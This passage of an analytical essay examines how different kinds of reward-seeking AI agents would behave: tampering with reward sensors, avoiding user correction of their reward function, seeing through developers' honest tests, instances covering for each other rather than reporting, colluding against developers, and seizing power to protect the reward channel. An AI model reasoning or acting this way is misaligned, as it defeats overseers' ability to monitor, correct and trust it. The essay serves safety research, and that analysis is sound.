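where d_s is the distortion between the evaluation and the agent. Normally d_s leaves the number as it is, so r = ř. But the distortion is part of the state of the world, and the agent's actions change that state, so the agent can choose its distortion.

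In the chess example, a win earns 1 and a loss −1. Suppose an agent expects to win 60% of its games and lose the rest, so playing honestly earns 0.2 on average. It could instead rig its sensor to always report 1, and lose the game. The actual reward ř would then be −1, but the observed reward r would be 1. An agent that maximises r would rig the sensor. A utility agent, which applies a utility function to the state of the board, compares 0.2 with −1 and plays chess. Everitt and Hutter liken rigging the sensor to entering Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers the most pleasant delusions to anyone willing to become useless to the real world.

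No reward-seeker values ř for its own sake. To apply the equation to the different readings, we need to split r into three numbers, each of which may have its own distortion: the number used in the update, the number on the agent's screen and the number in the register. An own-reward agent wants to distort the first or the second, depending on what it takes reward to be, and a register agent wants to distort the third. An any-reward agent cares about the sum of d_j(ř_j) over all recipients j, so it won't tamper with its own distortion if doing so would reduce the other recipients' total reward by more than it increased its own.

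Everitt and Hutter also propose an agent that treats reward as evidence about what the principal wants, but that isn't enough to prevent wireheading. If the agent fixed its sensor to report 1, it would take the 1 as evidence that it had reached a very good state. They show that this agent ranks its actions exactly as a reward-maximiser does.

So Everitt and Hutter add a constraint. For each state it might reach, the agent predicts the reward it will observe and the evaluation it would expect from its beliefs about the principal. It may take only actions for which the two predictions agree. An agent with no idea which positions are good gives each of three possible rewards a probability of 1/3. After fixing its sensor at 1, it would expect to observe 1 almost with certainty. The two predictions disagree, so the constraint excludes the action. They compare fixing the sensor to looking in the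 fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

Under this constraint, the value of an action no longer depends on r, and the agent maximises only what it believes the principal wants. The method still needs suitable starting beliefs about the principal, and it leaves open how to specify them. It's also a proposal for how to build an agent, so if training had already produced an agent that valued r, that agent would have no reason to adopt the constraint.

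### Judging the future by today's reward function

An ordinary reward-maximiser has a reason to rewrite the program that implements its reward function, because it expects to receive whatever reward the new version produces. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that an agent should instead use its present reward function to judge every future it considers. Everitt and colleagues call this a current-reward-function agent and work out when it has no motive to tamper with its reward function.

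Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the reward function in force at that time. At time k, the two agents maximise

- ordinary agent: Σ_(t > k) R(S_t; Θ_t)
- current-reward-function agent: Σ_(t > k) R(S_t; Θ_k)

In the second sum, the reward function is always Θ_k, which the agent already has and can no longer change. Rewriting the program changes only later versions of Θ, which don't appear in the sum.

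Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function gives +1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. The agent can flip either value by standing on a particular tile. If it visits the user's tile, the user corrects both values.

In a grid with two rocks and one diamond, an ordinary agent flips the value of diamonds from −1 to +1, moves everything into the goal area and receives 3 per step. A current-reward-function agent judges the same outcome by the current values and gets 2 − 1 = 1, which is worse than the 2 it gets from the rocks alone. It therefore has no reason to flip the value of diamonds.

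The agent may still have a reason to keep its reward function as it is. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, if the agent foresees that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then, it avoids the user, because the user would correct the function and the corrected agent would remove the rocks. A second variant plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions. It neither seeks nor avoids changes to the function, and in the example it ends up with the user's correction and gathers diamonds. Designers can choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people change it.

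All of this assumes that the reward function scores only the state of the world, and not the reward function itself. That assumption fails for an agent that has come to value reward. An own-reward agent's current goal is to receive high reward from whatever function is running at the time, so a future in which it has rewritten the program to output 1 forever gets the highest possible score by that goal. A register agent likewise approves of any rewrite that puts a higher number in its register. The design removes the motive to tamper from an agent that values diamonds, much as Turner's rubbish-collecting AI has reason to leave the reward button alone, but an agent that values reward still has that motive.

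It also doesn't stop an agent from leaving its reward function intact and feeding it false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward function counts them. Bill Hibbard's remedy is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. An agent that remembers taping up the pictures doesn't believe that there are diamonds in the goal area, so it gets no reward for them. This requires that the reward function read the agent's beliefs correctly and that those beliefs be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts the second condition but points out that an agent with inaccurate beliefs has simpler problems than wireheading, such as hurting itself because it mistakes a dangerous object for a harmless one.

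### The box and the camera

The agents discussed so far know how their reward reaches them. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to work this out.

In a thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. The designers want an AI to improve the world, so they point a camera at the box. A program reads the digits in the camera's image and passes the number to the agent as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn from experience which actions lead to higher rewards.

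Every reward so far has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent can explain its past rewards equally well in two ways. Reward could be the number the box displays or the number the camera sees. Cohen calls the first explanation the distal model and the second the proximal model, because the camera is closer to the agent than the box.

To find out whether reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.7 and the paper shows 1. The agent receives a reward of 1, so it can no longer believe that reward is always the number on the box. From then on, it tries to make the camera see a high number, and the state of the world matters to it only so far as it affects the camera.

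In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out the assumptions that would lead the agent to use the paper. He assumes that a very capable agent will be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from, because many tasks require it to discover what it should be trying to do. He also assumes that it will plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes making sacrifices for useful information, and that it won't initially regard the box hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the camera hypothesis. Finally, he assumes that the agent will have a test available that requires little sacrifice.

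A rough calculation shows how these assumptions work together. Say that honest work earns 0.7 per step, and that the paper would earn 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is right. The test costs at most one step's reward, 0.7. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability p and has n steps left afterwards, it expects to gain

p × 0.3 × n

With p = 1/2, the test is worth doing if at least five steps remain. With p = 1/1,000, more than 2,333 steps must remain. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may never run the test, and Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave this way.

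He also thinks the assumption about plausibility fails for a program that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler theory than one in which a computer on some planet judges chess games, and moving pawns is a poor way to test the second theory. But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers to do its work can form the camera hypothesis with little added complexity.

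The designers might try to rule out the camera hypothesis by covering the camera themselves during training and pressing a button that means "this one doesn't count". The agent could then conclude that reward is the number the camera records whenever nobody is pressing the button. This theory is slightly more complicated, but it fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen leaves open whether designers could make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent would ignore it. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that no observation can refute the idea that the sending of the reward itself satisfied the designers.

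The two hypotheses are beliefs about what produces reward, while the readings of "reward" concern what an agent values, but each hypothesis can be matched to a reading. An agent that values the number on the box is a register agent, with the display as its register. An agent that values the number it receives is an own-reward agent in the input sense. With the paper in place, the own-reward agent receives 1, but the display, which the register agent values, still shows 0.7. The register agent would remove the paper because it needs the camera to see the display.

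The match depends on where the register is. Cohen also mentions the hypothesis that reward is the value of a particular memory cell inside the computer. If that cell is the register, holding up the paper raises the number in it, so a register agent would leave the paper where it is.

Cohen starts with an agent that already wants to maximise the reward it receives, so the agent can learn from the experiment only how to do that, not what to value. Turner objects that training needn't produce such an agent. Cohen replies in the interview that an agent moving through a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some of its observations, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and that it may be able to interfere with those observations. He also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. His reply is strongest for agents that see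 a score as they work and learn from it immediately. A language model normally doesn't see its reward, so it could run the experiment without learning the result.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short account of the same argument in The Conversation, also claims that the agent would want to secure its camera against all possible interference. This extends the argument from controlling reward to seeking power.

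### An offer of full control

A single choice can show how the goals differ. Suppose developers offer an agent full control of its own reward inside a sealed container. If it accepts, it can give itself a reward of 1.0, but nothing it does will affect anything outside the container. If it declines, it does an honest job that earns 0.7.

The job's effects on others matter too. Suppose it would fix a fault in another model's training, which would raise that model's reward by 0.5. The agent's present register stays outside the container, and the container has a new register of the same physical kind. The other model stores its reward in different hardware.

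| What the agent values | Accepting | Honest work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward in this episode | 1.0 | 0.7 | Accepts |
| Reward for a wide self that includes the other model | 1.0 | 1.2 | Works |
| Any reward | 1.0 | 1.2 | Works |
| The number in its present register | 0 | 0.7 | Works |
| Numbers in all registers of that kind | 1.0 | 0.7 | Accepts |

The any-reward agent turns down a perfect score because the job produces more reward in total. If x is the reward that the job brings to others, the agent declines the perfect score whenever 0.7 + x > 1.0, or x > 0.3. If the job brings no reward to others, it accepts. It would also accept if the container had room for a second learner that it could reward with 1.0, since the total inside would be 2.0.

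An own-reward agent should check what the container does with the number. If the developers freeze the agent's weights and only display a 1, an agent that values reward as an input is satisfied. An agent that values reward as an update gets no reward from this and would do better to work for 0.7. An agent that wants a high number in "the register that trains me" makes the same choice, because that number is its own reward.

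The choice in the first row can depend on how many episodes the agent cares about. Suppose the developers retire the model if it accepts. An agent that counts the next 100 episodes as its own would refuse, because accepting would gain it one point and lose it 70 points of honest reward. An agent that cares only about the current episode would still accept.

### Honest tests

Mallen proposes making an offer like this to real models. In an honest test, as Redwood Research describes it, developers truthfully offer a model full control over its weights and training process in an isolated container, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum or does something else they wouldn't want. The model will probably understand that misbehaving could stop the developers from deploying it. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should take the reward anyway, which would reveal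 its motive to the developers.

Mallen expects this to work even if the model slightly wants long-term power, because the immediate reward would outweigh that desire. An agent that wants above all to influence how the deployed model behaves would decline, because it could lose that influence by accepting, and a schemer would decline for a similar reason. Mallen also allows that a model could get through all its training by pursuing reward and still refuse the offer in an honest test. It would have learned to do what gets a model selected, so it might suspect a trick if offered a high reward that leads to being discarded.

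The biggest practical difficulty is that the model may not believe the offer. It can't easily tell whether the developers will interrupt it as soon as it touches the reward, and then train it not to do so again. Suppose it thinks the offer is genuine with probability q, and expects a reward of 0 if it isn't. Accepting is then worth q, so an own-reward agent accepts only if q is above 70%. If it expects a penalty of −1 for falling for a trick, accepting is worth q − (1 − q), and q must be above 85%. A sceptical own-reward agent would therefore do the honest work and look just like an agent that cared about the work.

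Developers could try to earn the model's trust by building a reputation for honesty, or train it to be more trusting, though Mallen warns that both might fail. Training against the test by penalising the model for accepting offers would make matters worse. The model may stay interested in reward but learn that such offers aren't honest, so the next test wouldn't detect that interest. The same training could also favour agents that avoid detection because they want to be deployed.

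Besides using honest tests, developers can look for a reward-seeker by keeping some high-quality graders out of training and checking whether the model scores worse with them. They may also catch it trying to seize control of its reward during ordinary work. A model that cares only about the current episode has little reason to be careful, because it gets no second chance and doesn't mind what happens to it afterwards.

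A refusal is hard to interpret, even from a model that believes the offer, because an any-reward agent, an agent with a wide self, an agent attached to its old register and an agent that just likes doing good work might all refuse. Acceptance is ambiguous too, since an obedient model might take an offer of control as an invitation to use it. Varying the offer would help distinguish some of these cases. If a model works when the job brings another developer's model 0.5 points, but takes the container when the job brings that model only 0.1, it behaves as an any-reward agent would. An agent that valued only its own reward would take the container both times.

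## What each reading predicts about copies

The sealed container tests what one agent does with its own reward. When there are copies, an agent that values its own reward must also determine which rewards are its own. Identical copies that each want reward for themselves can end up wanting different things.

### Agents in slots

Laurent Orseau, who had earlier studied the delusion box with Mark Ring, built a mathematical model of copying in two companion chapters. The first, *The Multi-slot Framework*, appeared in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider, 2014). A slot is a place that can store and run an agent's program, such as a computer or a robot's body. At each step, every agent acts. The environment then copies, moves or deletes agents, and each remaining agent receives an observation that includes its reward. An agent remembers its past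 actions and observations, but it can't see which slot it is in or whether it has copies. To simplify the problem, Orseau assumes that agents in different slots don't affect each other.

Without copying, there is no doubt about which future rewards belong to an agent. With copying, Orseau finds no single obvious answer. The agent could count the rewards of all its copies, of the first copy only, or of whichever copy does worst. It could count the rewards of every agent with the same history, even one with a different origin. It could even count whatever reward arrives in the t-th prime-numbered slot at step t. Orseau treats all of these as valid definitions and develops three agents:

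- The copy-centred agent counts the future rewards of all its copies.
- The static slot agent counts only the rewards it receives in one fixed slot, like a saver who cares about the balance of a single bank account.
- The dynamic slot agent works out which slot it is probably in now, and counts only the rewards it receives there.

The copy-centred agent identifies itself with its information, and the other two identify themselves with a location. Suppose an action leaves the copy-centred agent with k copies, and copy j receives r_j at the next step and has a future worth V_j. Leaving out uncertainty, the action is worth

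V = (1/k) Σ_j (r_j + γV_j)

Orseau uses an average because a plain sum might have no finite value. If the number of copies doubled at every step and γ were 0.9, the terms would grow by a factor of 1.8 per step.

When it is copied, the dynamic slot agent may have to plan around a successor with different aims, although nobody has changed its program. Suppose the agent is in slot 1 and knows that the environment will copy it into slots 1 and 2 and show both copies the same thing. The agent wants reward in slot 1. Its successor there won't know which slot it is in, even if, like Lewis's gods, it knows everything else about the world. The successor will therefore give each slot a 50% chance of being its own and act for the sake of both.

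### Two teleporters

Orseau's model grew out of a question about personal identity that Derek Parfit discusses in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If a machine scans and dismantles a traveller's body and rebuilds it far away, is the person who steps out the same person?

In the second chapter, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (Orseau, 2014), ideal agents face two versions of such a machine. With the first, the agent can stay for a reward of R′ or move to another slot for a reward of R. The chapter's abstract describes this as copying, but the move empties the old slot at once, so only one agent ever exists. With the second, the agent can again stay for R′ or trigger a copy. The copy in the new slot receives R, while the one in the old slot receives 0 and disappears a step later. If R′ is above zero, the agents choose as follows.

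| Agent | Moving at once | Copying, then deleting the original |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred | Accepts if R > R′ | Accepts if R > R′(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) |
| Static slot | Declines | Declines |
| Dynamic slot | Declines | Declines |
| AIXI, after enough experience | Accepts if R > R′ | Accepts if R > R′ |

The factor (2 − γ)/(1 − γ) is 11 when γ = 0.9 and 101 when γ = 0.99. For example, if γ = 0.9 and R′ = 1, staying forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. If the agent uses the second machine once and then stays put, the surviving copy gets R and then a future worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while the other copy gets nothing. The average of R + 9 and 0 is greater than 10 only if R is greater than 11.

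This high threshold comes from averaging. An agent with a wide self, as defined by U_wide, adds the rewards up instead. With the same discounting, it would value using the machine at R + 9, because the doomed copy contributes zero to the sum, and it would accept any R above 1. So two agents could agree that all their copies are "me", yet one would need eleven times as much reward as the other to teleport. Training with a fixed number of copies would not favour either agent, because the sum is then the average times that number.

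Copying can also leave an agent with nothing to decide. Orseau describes an environment in which every agent splits in two at each step, whatever it does, with one copy observing 0 and the other 1. After ten steps there are 1,024 agents, one for each possible string of ten digits. If observing 1 counts as a reward of 1, a copy-centred agent expects 0.5 per step from any plan. Yet eventually one copy will have exactly the same experiences as an agent playing chess.

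Both slot agents decline because they would lose everything they count if they left the slot. A static slot agent differs slightly from a fixed-register agent because it counts only rewards that it receives itself. A fixed-register agent would value the outcome just as much if a different program took over the slot and stored the same number in the register.

AIXI accepts whenever R is greater than R′, and it never expects deletion. Any copy that can still make the choice has survived every earlier deletion, so its history contains only the rewards of survivors. Training data could similarly leave out deleted instances. Suppose staying earns 0.7, while copying leaves one instance with 1.0 and another, which is soon deleted, with 0. If the training software records both, copying earns 0.5 on average and training discourages it. If the software discards the deleted instance's episode, copying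 appears to earn 1.0 and training reinforces it.

Orseau also considers agents that must learn what kind of world they are in. A learning copy-centred agent makes the same choices as an informed one if it considers only worlds that contain the second machine. Orseau expects that an agent without this restriction would behave much like AIXI, since it could not learn from any observation that it had a copy.

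If R equals R′ and someone forces the learning static slot agent to follow one routine for long enough, it keeps following that routine forever, even if the routine is to teleport at every step. It believes that it has been in its own slot all along and that changing the routine might take it out. Its belief about which slot is its own therefore depends on what it was forced to do. The same might be true of a model that learned in training which instances to count as itself.

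### Making a copy or giving way to one

In Orseau's experiments, the agent can never make a copy and keep running alongside it. Suppose an agent can earn 0.7 by working alone. It could instead spend some of its time setting up a copy, which would lower its own reward to 0.6, while the copy earned 0.7 in a separate episode. Or it could let the developers delete it before it earns anything and start a copy that earns 0.9. Any copy stores its reward in a different register of the same kind.

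| What the agent values | Work alone | Make a copy | Give way to a copy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for this instance | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | Works alone |
| Total reward for all its copies | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | Makes a copy |
| Average reward for its copies | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.9 | Gives way |
| Any reward | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | Makes a copy |
| The number in its present register | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | Works alone |
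| Numbers in all registers of that kind | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | Makes a copy |

The agent that averages lets a new copy replace it because only one copy exists at a time, as with Orseau's first machine. If the developers started the new copy one step before deleting the original, the average would be 0.45, and the agent would rather work alone.

The own-reward agent in the first row takes "me" to mean one running instance. If it identified itself with its memories instead, it would let the new copy take its place, because the copy would have all of those memories.

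The timing of the deletion also matters. The training software can compute the update without a running instance, so an agent that values reward as an update loses nothing if the developers shut it down after its last action, but an agent that values reward as an input needs to be running when the number arrives.

An own-reward agent might still want copies as helpers, for example if a copy's help would raise the agent's reward from 0.7 to 0.9. But the copy would want reward for itself, not for its maker. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises this problem for copies that run where nobody trains them. Such a copy probably expects no reward, so it's unclear why it would help the instance that started it, or do anything in particular. It might help anyway because it has learned to work that way. An any-reward agent doesn't have this problem, since its copy would have the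 same goal.

### Reporting another instance

Developers can use one instance of a model to check another's work. Redwood Research expects an instance that wants only its own reward to readily report another if it is rewarded for doing so.

An invented example shows how the different kinds of reward-seeker would behave. Instance B cheated on a task, and instance A, which has the same weights, has to say whether B cheated. If A reports B, A gets 1.0 and B gets 0. If A covers for B, A gets 0.6 and B gets 1.0. A gets less for covering because someone may check the case and mark A's answer wrong.

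| What A values | Reporting | Covering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward in this episode | 1.0 | 0.6 | Reports |
| Reward for all instances with its weights | 1.0 | 1.6 | Covers |
| Any reward | 1.0 | 1.6 | Covers |
| The number in the register that holds A's reward | 1.0 | 0.6 | Reports |
| The number in the register that holds B's reward | 0 | 1.0 | Covers |
| Numbers in all registers of that kind | 1.0 | 1.6 | Covers |

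A fixed-register agent running as instance A could value the register that holds instance B's reward. If training gave all instances this goal, they would all try to increase the reward of whichever instance used that register.

An any-reward agent and one that identifies with its weights would both cover for B in this example. If B were a rival developer's model, only the any-reward agent would cover for it. Suppose instead that B still shared the agent's weights, but its cheating also reduced a third, unrelated model's reward by 0.8, and a report would undo the loss. Covering would then bring a total of only 0.8, so the any-reward agent would report B. An agent that identified with its weights would ignore the third model's loss and still cover for B.

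The own-reward agent reports B because it expects the grader to reward that answer. It would accuse an innocent instance if it expected a higher reward for doing so. Mallen therefore expects reward-seeking checkers to report misbehaviour only as long as developers can recognise it when they inspect the case. When developers can't, the checker may no longer expect a reward for reporting.

Covering for B doesn't prove that A values B's reward. An agent that mainly wanted its model to stay in use might also cover for B, since a report could lead the developers to withdraw the weights that both instances share.

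### One score for several instances

Developers can align the interests of A and B by giving them a joint score. If each instance receives the sum of the two rewards, A gets 1.0 for reporting and 1.6 for covering, so even an own-reward agent covers. Its goal is the same as before, but both instances now belong to one episode.

Redwood Research describes how this could happen on a large scale if training continues during deployment. Developers might reward each action according to its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment. The agent might then treat the deployment as one episode, and its instances could all work together, including against the developers. Dividing the work into small jobs with separate rewards gives the instances less reason to collude, but it also makes them worse at working together on the project.

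A joint score also raises the question of how to count reward. Suppose ten instances can work as a team and receive one score of 0.8, or work separately and receive 0.5 each. An own-reward agent prefers the team because 0.8 is more than 0.5. For an any-reward agent, the team's score is worth 8 if it counts once for each recipient, but only 0.8 if it counts once. Working separately is worth 5 either way, so its choice depends on how the team's score is counted. An agent that values all registers of a certain kind prefers separate work if the software keeps the team's score in a single register, since that register holds only 0.8 and the ten separate ones hold 5 in total.

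If the developers instead divided the 0.8 equally, each team member would receive 0.08. An own-reward agent would then prefer to work alone, and an any-reward agent would too, because the team's total would be only 0.8.

### Cooperation between twins

When instances have separate rewards, two own-reward agents each want reward for themselves. Even if their weights are identical, they have no shared outcome to work towards, so it may seem that they would never cooperate. Two any-reward agents do want the same outcome, as do two agents that value the same register.

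But an agent can cooperate with a copy without valuing the copy's reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies ideal agents that maximise their own reward but, unlike AIXI, treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its choice can give it evidence about what similar agents will do. This matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

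The reporting example becomes a twin prisoner's dilemma if A and B have both cheated, each checks the other, and each instance's episode includes both its checking and its original work. A's total reward is then:

| | B covers | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A covers | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| A reports | 2.0 | 1.0 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory compares what its options would bring about. Reporting gives A an extra 0.4 whatever B does, so A reports. An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the option that would be the best news about its situation. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B makes the same choice as A. The two options are then worth

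- covering: 1.6p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + p
- reporting: 1.0p + 2.0(1 − p) = 2 − p

A covers if p is above 0.7. It still wants only its own reward, but it expects to get more if it makes the choice it hopes B will make.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that this reasoning is rational for agents with a common origin, such as instances of one base model. They also prove that an agent that favours simple hypotheses will expect its surroundings, including any other agents, to be somewhat similar to itself. A world with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two different agents. When these ideal agents play games with each other, each ends up with a strategy that is nearly the best according to its own beliefs, provided it considers the true world possible.

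These results don't show that trained language models would reason the same way. Mallen says reinforcement learning should, in theory, select for agents that follow causal decision theory. That seems right for this dilemma if training adjusts each instance's choice according to that instance's reward alone. Reporting earns 0.4 more whatever B chooses, so the updates favour it. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained with REINFORCE likewise learned to defect against its past self.

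The dilemma also disappears if checking is a separate episode from the original work, because B's report can then lower A's reward for the work but not for checking. An own-reward agent that cares only about the current episode would report B even if certain that B would report it in return.

### Paying helpers back

Own-reward instances could also cooperate through exchange. One instance might promise the others later reward if they help it gain control of the reward system now, but they may not be able to trust the promise.

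The problem of Parfit's hitchhiker, which Mallen raises for separate actions within one episode, applies equally to separate instances. An own-reward instance in control of the reward system would have no selfish reason to help its helpers in return. Helpers that foresaw this would not help, just as a driver who foresaw that the traveller wouldn't pay would leave him stranded.

Even if the instances expected repayment, each might leave the work to the others. Suppose a joint plan would raise every instance's reward from 0.7 to 1.0, including those that hadn't helped. The risk of being caught by the developers lowers a helper's expected reward by 0.05. If one more helper makes the plan 2 percentage points more likely to succeed, helping adds only 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 to that instance's expected reward, so it does better by not helping.

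Whoever ended up in control could try to reward only the instances that had helped, but would have to judge which ones those were. Suppose the plan has a 50% chance of success, and ignore the small effect of any one helper. If helpers have a 90% chance of being rewarded and the others have a 20% chance, an instance gains 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.105 by helping, more than the 0.05 it gives up. If the judgements are poor and the chances are 60% and 40%, it gains only 0.03, so it holds back again.

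But Mallen doesn't think selfishness offers much protection here, just as with separate actions, because repayment would take so little. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar point about developers. If an AI wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score, developers can grant this without changing the deployed model's weights.

Let b be the amount by which repayment raises a helper's reward, c the cost to the instance that pays, and w the weight it gives to the helper's reward compared with its own. It repays if

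wb > c

With b = 0.3 and c = 0.001, an instance would return a helper's favor if w, the weight it gives to others' rewards, is above 1/300, or about 0.3%. In the original reporting example, A gives up 0.4 to bring B 1.0, so A covers for B only if w is above 40%. An instance with a w of 1% would report B and still return a helper's favor. So would an instance with a general habit of accepting bargains that help others a lot while giving up almost nothing itself. So evidence that instances readily report each other would not show that they could never cooperate in a larger scheme.

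The helpers would still need a reason to accept the offer. In the original example, A already gets 1.0 for reporting, so if that is the highest possible reward, no promise could give A a selfish reason to cover. Suppose instead that an honest report earned only 0.7, while covering earned 1.0 with repayment and 0.6 without it. A would then cover if it thought repayment was more than 25% likely. Developers can therefore make such offers less tempting by giving honest work a reward close to the maximum.

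The helper also has to value the promised reward. An agent that cares only about rewards it receives soon after acting would ignore a promise of reward much later. Mallen also suggests that developers could avoid keeping records of what checking instances did, so that nobody could later use the records to reinforce those actions. It's unclear how much this would help, because an instance might respond to the prospect of other kinds of reward.

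## What each reading predicts about protecting the reward channel

Instances would help each other seize the reward system only if controlling it were worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable enough reward-maximiser would have good reason to intervene in how it receives its reward. Once it can set its own reward to the maximum, it can do better only by making sure that nothing ever interrupts it.

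### Six assumptions

The thought experiment with the box and the camera rests on four assumptions, and two more turn it into an argument about power. In the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen sets out all six:

1. The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty.
3. It doesn't dismiss the idea that reward comes from the physical signal itself.
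4. It can test this idea at little cost.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tries to control the signal. Under the fifth, some course of action probably gives it lasting control, perhaps through other programs that it secretly starts to work on its behalf. The sixth is needed because people would try to stop it. Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation that the agent would keep trying to raise the probability that its camera sees a 1 forever. More energy can always reduce the danger from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

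Cohen makes this claim only about AI that could take over the infrastructure people would need to stop it. Cohen thinks human-level AI would not be dangerous in this way unless it helped create something more capable. Most objections to the argument are that one of its six assumptions is false, and most designs meant to avoid its conclusion are intended to make one of them false.

| Objection or design | Assumption it denies | Cohen's reply |
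|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't produce agents that pursue reward | 1 | Agents that do well in many unfamiliar settings have to work out what produces reward |
| The agent stays close to what a person would do | 2 | This may limit how far it can surpass people |
| The agent knows only a small artificial world, such as a chessboard | 3 | Most useful work involves the real world |
| The agent cares only about the near future | 4 | Many developers will want agents that plan far ahead |
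| The agent stops learning after training | 4 | Continued learning is too useful for most developers to give up |
| The agent works in a sealed room | 5 | This could succeed, but few developers will go to the trouble |
| AI never becomes capable enough to outwit people | 6 | Very advanced agents would have little difficulty |

Part of the evidence for the first objection, Turner's, is that people mostly don't pursue their own reinforcement. Cohen answers that people aren't pure reinforcement learners. Some of their goals are innate, such as an attraction to other people that appears before any romantic experience, so it makes sense that they want things besides dopamine. But this answer weakens Cohen's case when the agent is a language model. Much of what a language model does comes from pretraining on text, which could supply goals other than reward, as genes do for people.

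Cohen wrote the essay for a prize competition and assigned a probability to each way the argument might fail, deliberately choosing figures that favoured survival. One is a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails for every dangerously capable agent that incautious developers build. Combined with the chances that governments or others prevent such agents, the figures give at most a 61% chance of survival. They are one person's judgements, and someone who doubts that training produces reward-maximisers would think the assumptions far more than 10% likely to fail.

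### What a safer channel is worth

How much an agent would do to protect its reward depends on how far ahead it looks. Take an agent that receives a reward of 1 at each step and has a discount factor of 0.99. After each step, there is a probability h that something ends its reward for good. A later reward counts only if no interruption comes first, so the expected return is

V = 1 / (1 − 0.99(1 − h))

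The risk of interruption acts like extra discounting. If the episode lasts only ten steps, the sum stops after ten terms.

| Risk of interruption per step | Expected return, no time limit | Expected return, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 9.5 |
| 0% | 100 | 9.6 |

Cutting the risk from 5% to 0.1% gains about 74 points for the agent with no time limit but only 1.8 for the ten-step agent. If an agent earns nothing while it builds defences, and the risk stays at 5% until they are ready, the agent with no time limit would spend up to 27 steps building them and the ten-step agent only one. A short horizon therefore removes most of the motive to build defences, which is why Cohen counts short-sightedness as a serious challenge to the fourth assumption.

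The table also shows that protection soon brings diminishing returns. With no time limit, removing the last 0.1% of risk adds only 9 points. If building defences reduced the agent's reward, it would at some point stop improving them. But the agent that Cohen and Hutter describe already receives a reward of 1 whatever it does. It gives up no reward by building more, so it would make even an improvement worth a thousandth of a point. If it also had a slight wish to leave people alone, or a slight dislike of effort, it might stop much earlier.

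### When the agent would rather stop

The sign of the reward matters as much as the horizon. If the agent receives −0.1 at each step, its expected return is −1.7 with a 5% risk of interruption and −9.1 with a 0.1% risk. If termination counts as 0, the agent would prefer to stop immediately, and protecting the channel would lower its expected return.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that this zero can enter an agent's calculations without anyone choosing it. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it will make no more observations and take no more actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, the agent gives itself a 5% chance of dying. They prove that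 a value-maximising agent treats this chance exactly like a 5% chance of entering a state with a reward of 0 forever.

They then consider a version of AIXI that knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided that some other action is worth more than 0. If rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. So a designer who shifted the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] would turn an agent that preserves itself into one that seeks death. In most of reinforcement learning theory, subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change what an agent does, but it does here because it lowers the value of staying alive and leaves the value of death at 0.

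AIXI has to learn about its environment, and as with the teleporters, it can do so only from steps it has survived. It therefore becomes more and more confident that it will survive, whatever the true risk. Martin and colleagues point out that it can still believe that an action it never takes would kill it. Such an agent could avoid a known danger while doing nothing about a constant background risk.

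For a language model, training may not determine whether an interruption is good or bad. The usual update subtracts the average reward, so the effect depends on how the reward the software records for an interrupted episode compares with that average. If the software records 0 and completed attempts average 0.7, training teaches the model to avoid interruptions. If completed attempts average −0.1, the same 0 teaches the model to seek them. If the software discards interrupted episodes, training directly teaches neither.

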